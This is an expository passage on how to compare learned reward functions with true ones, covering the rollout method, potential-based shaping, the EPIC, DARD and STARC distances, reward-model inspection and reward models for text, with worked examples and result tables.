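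*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls the usual approach the "rollout method": training a policy on the learned reward and examining what it does. A good reward can fail this test if the algorithm trains the policy badly. The test can also miss errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. The rollout method is also slow. On one simple task, training policies on five rewards took over four hours, while a quick version of the paper's method for comparing rewards directly took only 17 seconds.

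### Different numbers, same best policy

Averaging the size of the difference between two rewards at every step is an unreliable way to compare them, because very different values can lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying a reward by 100 changes every value but not the ranking of policies. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and its negation differ very little by this measure if all the values are tiny, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

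Potential-based shaping also changes a reward's values without changing the best policy. Programmers often use it to guide an agent towards a distant goal. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. The potential gained on entering a state cancels the potential lost on leaving it, so in an endless task the return changes only by −Φ of the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, apart from rescaling, this is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

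For example, a robot chooses at each step whether to be in room A or room B next, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends in B. With γ = 0.9, doubling this reward and shaping it with Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = 0 gives −1 for staying in A, −8 for moving from A to B, 9 for moving back and 2 for staying in B. A robot that starts in A still does best by moving to B for good, even though the largest single reward is for leaving B. Its return is −8 + 18 = 10, compared with −10 for staying in A and about 0.5 for going back and forth. Without the shaping, the doubled reward would give 20, 0 and about 10.5, so the shaping lowers each return by exactly 10.

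### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both kinds of change, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The first step puts each reward R into a canonical form, which is the same however the reward has been shaped:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here a is the action, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for steps from s′, subtracts the average reward for steps from s, and subtracts a constant. For the shaped reward above, the average is −4.5 for steps from A, 5.5 for steps from B and 0.5 overall. The canonical reward for moving from A to B is therefore −8 + 0.9 × 5.5 + 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

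The second step calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The table compares four other rewards with the true one. Each cell gives the original value and then the canonical one, with all four steps counted equally.

| Step | True reward | Doubled and shaped | 1 for staying in the same room | Negated | Always 1 |
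|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 → −0.5 | −1 → −1 | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0 |
| A to B | 1 → 0.5 | −8 → 1 | 0 → −0.5 | −1 → −0.5 | 1 → 0 |
| B to A | 0 → −0.5 | 9 → −1 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 1 → 0 |
| B to B | 1 → 0.5 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0.5 | −1 → −0.5 | 1 → 0 |
| Correlation with true reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Undefined |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | Undefined |

Without the canonical form, the shaped reward's correlation with the true one would be −0.57 and its distance 0.89, worse than the distance of about 0.71 for an unrelated reward. On the Hopper task, Gleave and colleagues also found a distance of about 0.71 between rewards for running and rewards for doing backflips.

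The EPIC distance is undefined for a constant reward. The reward's canonical form is zero everywhere, so its variance is zero, and computing the correlation would require dividing by zero. A learned reward is rarely exactly constant, but one that is nearly constant can get almost any score. The distance will be about 0.71 if its small variations are noise, but close to 0 if they follow the true reward, because EPIC ignores scale.

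EPIC also assigns a distance of 0 to rewards that differ only by a constant. This is correct for endless tasks, which the theory assumes, but not for tasks that a fall can end. For example, subtracting 10 from Hopper's true reward at every step would teach the robot to fall as soon as possible, but the EPIC distance would still be 0. EPIC therefore cannot detect when a constant shift has given a reward the wrong sign, an error that matters a great deal when episodes vary in length.

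### Does a small distance predict a good policy?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from data generated with the true reward. One came from preference learning and another from regression on the true reward's values. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from recordings of an expert while training a policy. The team also wrote a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher value than at the goal.

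The table shows each learned reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the average true return of policies trained from scratch on that learned reward. Returns closer to zero are better. In the changed maze, the wall is in a different place.

| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert's actions | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
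|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference learning | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, scores states | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, scores states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance clearly separates the good from the bad under all three coverage distributions. But Mirage looks almost perfect when the steps come from random actions or from the expert, because neither goes near the distant spot. A policy trained on Mirage goes directly to that spot. A reward model that overrates a rare kind of answer has the same problem, and a direct comparison finds it only if the coverage distribution includes the place where the reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering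 a broad range of plausible steps. When they deliberately used random actions confined to a small area away from the goal, the regression reward was farther from the true reward (0.705) than the worse of the two AIRL rewards (0.558).

They also prove an upper limit on the regret of the best policy for the learned reward:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D$$

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward's values, and K is larger when the coverage distribution rarely includes steps that the two policies take. The limit can be very loose. In the two-room example, K is 4 and no policy can lose more than 10, so the formula gives a limit below 10 only when the distance is less than about 0.02.

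### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC pairs states at random to calculate the canonical form. Many of these pairs are impossible steps, such as a robot jumping across a room in an instant. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, since a step that is impossible in training may be possible elsewhere. But a learned reward was not trained on such steps, so its values for them may be meaningless.

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) constructed a reward that was equivalent to the true one on every possible step and random on impossible ones. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, this reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.53, although policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the true reward.

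Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose which steps to average over. From each state, it samples actions and predicts where they lead, so it scores the reward mostly on steps that could happen. The table compares the two distances for learned rewards, using random actions for coverage.

| Task and reward | EPIC | DARD | Return of trained policy |
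|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls, regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls, preference learning | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preference learning | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In the first task, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. EPIC placed both learned rewards about as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward, yet policies trained on them outperformed the policy trained on the true reward, which scored 9.6. On Reacher, EPIC placed the preference-learned reward slightly closer to the true reward than it placed the regression reward, although the preference-learned reward led to a much worse policy. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.05 and 0.06 were too similar to indicate that one policy's return would be less than half the other's.

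DARD needs an accurate model of the environment. It also works poorly when all steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, since small errors in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences. Wulfe and colleagues found this in a maze where the reward changes smoothly with distance from the goal.

### When a small distance guarantees low regret

Skalse and colleagues object to EPIC's limit on regret because it depends on the size of the reward's values instead of what is at stake. Losing 1 point of return is serious if the best and worst policies differ by only 1.1 points, even if some steps in the reward function are worth thousands. They call a distance d "sound" if some constant U satisfies

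$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\; d(R_1,R_2)$$

whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. J₁ is the return under R₁, so the left-hand side is the loss under R₁ from switching to a policy that R₂ favours. The condition covers any two policies, including partly trained ones, whereas the original EPIC result covers only optimal policies.

EPIC is not sound, meaning that a small distance between two rewards does not guarantee low regret. Suppose two rewards agree on enormous values for impossible steps and are exact opposites on every step a robot can take. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible steps, they dominate the correlation and the distance is close to 0, although the best policy under one reward is the worst under the other. EPIC can also give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. Skalse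 and colleagues show that DARD has this second fault too, and they note that nobody had proved a regret bound for it.

Their family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), removes one more irrelevant difference. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, paying 1 in both cases is equivalent to paying 2 in one and 0 in the other, because only the average affects a policy's expected return. One version of STARC's canonical form is

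$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big]$$

V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and S′ is a state the action can actually lead to. The formula measures how much better an action is than following the fixed policy. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

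Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound, and that a large distance always means some switch between policies would cause a large loss. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. But the constant U in the regret bound depends on the environment, so a distance of 0.3 doesn't translate directly into a percentage of return lost. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions.

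A constant reward has a STARC distance because the definition leaves a canonical reward of zero unchanged instead of dividing it by its norm. With the usual Euclidean norm, a reward equivalent to the true reward is at distance 0 from it, a constant reward is at 1, an uncorrelated reward is at 1.41 and a negated reward is at 2.

Estimates from samples can be far from these values. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the distance should be 0. The estimates for a random reward and the negated reward were 1.38 and 1.71. The three rewards are in the right order, but 0.90 would be hard to interpret without the other two estimates, so trivial baselines are useful here too.

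They also compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. These results also depended on how they measured size and distance. One choice raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and another lowered an EPIC variant's to 0.052. Errors in learned rewards are less random than the differences between these pairs, so STARC's advantage may be different in practice. Researchers may also have samples of only a few of the possible steps, a problem that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses.

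### Retraining in a changed environment

The rollout method becomes a stricter test if the researcher discards the original policy and trains a new one on the learned reward, preferably in a different environment. In the maze experiment, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Someone who tested only those policies would have approved both rewards. New policies trained on the same rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze, so the rewards had been adequate only for the steps the original policies took.

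Moving the wall tests whether the reward describes the goal or only one route to it, since policies from the original maze run into the new wall. In this experiment, the change revealed little that retraining in the original maze had not. It could reveal more about rewards that have the same best policy in only one environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two such rewards, with an EPIC distance of 0.27, in a small grid world with a cliff. The same path is best under both rewards on firm ground, but a safer route is best under one of them when the floor is slippery.

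The results of retraining still depend on how well the algorithm works. In the changed maze, the preference-learned reward produced better policies than the true reward did, which could not happen if the algorithm always found the best policy. Episode endings can also lead a bad reward to produce a good policy in the new environment, so this test also needs a constant-reward control.

### Inspecting what the reward responds to

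In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for errors in a learned reward by finding which parts of an image affect it. In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. They trained a reward model on the true reward's values and calculated how much its output would change with a small change to each pixel. The model responded almost entirely to the image after the move, although the true reward also uses the image before the move to locate the goal.

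This suggested that the model's reward depended only on whether a goal was visible, since an agent that reaches the goal covers it. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on hand-edited images. The reward was close to 1 when they removed the goal, and close to 0 when they put the agent on the goal but added a second one.

Even so, policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, including in a version with two goals. The model still gave a lower reward when the agent was away from a goal than when it covered one. Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that made all the goals disappear.

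They also examined reward models for Atari games. The Breakout model responded mostly to the ball, but the Seaquest model responded to the score on the screen. They differed because Breakout updates its score one step too late to help predict the reward. The Seaquest result confirms that Christiano and colleagues had good reason to cover the score.

When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display from Seaquest, the learned reward became much noisier. Policies trained on it scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. But removing the display also lowered the scores of policies trained on the true reward, from 1,746 to 934, so the drop from 712 to 540 is poor evidence that the noisier reward harmed training.

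Inspection can explain how a reward model works, but it doesn't show which errors will affect a policy, partly because harmless differences, such as shaping, look like any others. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) addresses this by converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before displaying it, and reports that the result is often much easier to understand.

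### Reward models for text

All three distances need a true reward, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest training a substitute on a large set of human judgements, or comparing several learned rewards and trusting the largest group that agrees. But agreement is weak evidence if the rewards share a bias, and reward models for text often share a length bias. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for datasets that include the true rewards.

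Recent work applies EPIC distance to reward models that take images as input. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reduced the EPIC distance between such models and the true reward in every environment tested. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC distance as a training objective, which makes the metric less useful as an independent test of the same model.

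The calculation would be easy to adapt to a chatbot. A reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer, so the equivalent of removing shaping is to subtract the model's average score for each prompt. Researchers could then correlate the results for two reward models. But human preferences over text don't provide a true score for each answer or show which answers a future policy will write.

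*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an upper bound on the difference in true reward between two policies trained from the same language model with different reward models. The bound is proportional to the root-mean-square difference between the reward models' scores on the original language model's answers. Calculating this root-mean-square difference doesn't require true scores.

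The constant of proportionality can be very large. Suppose two reward models agree except on one answer in 10,000, which the second model overrates by 2 points. The root-mean-square difference is only 0.02. Yet in the earlier example of a rare flaw, the same size and frequency of error caused 69% of the best policy's answers to have the flaw.
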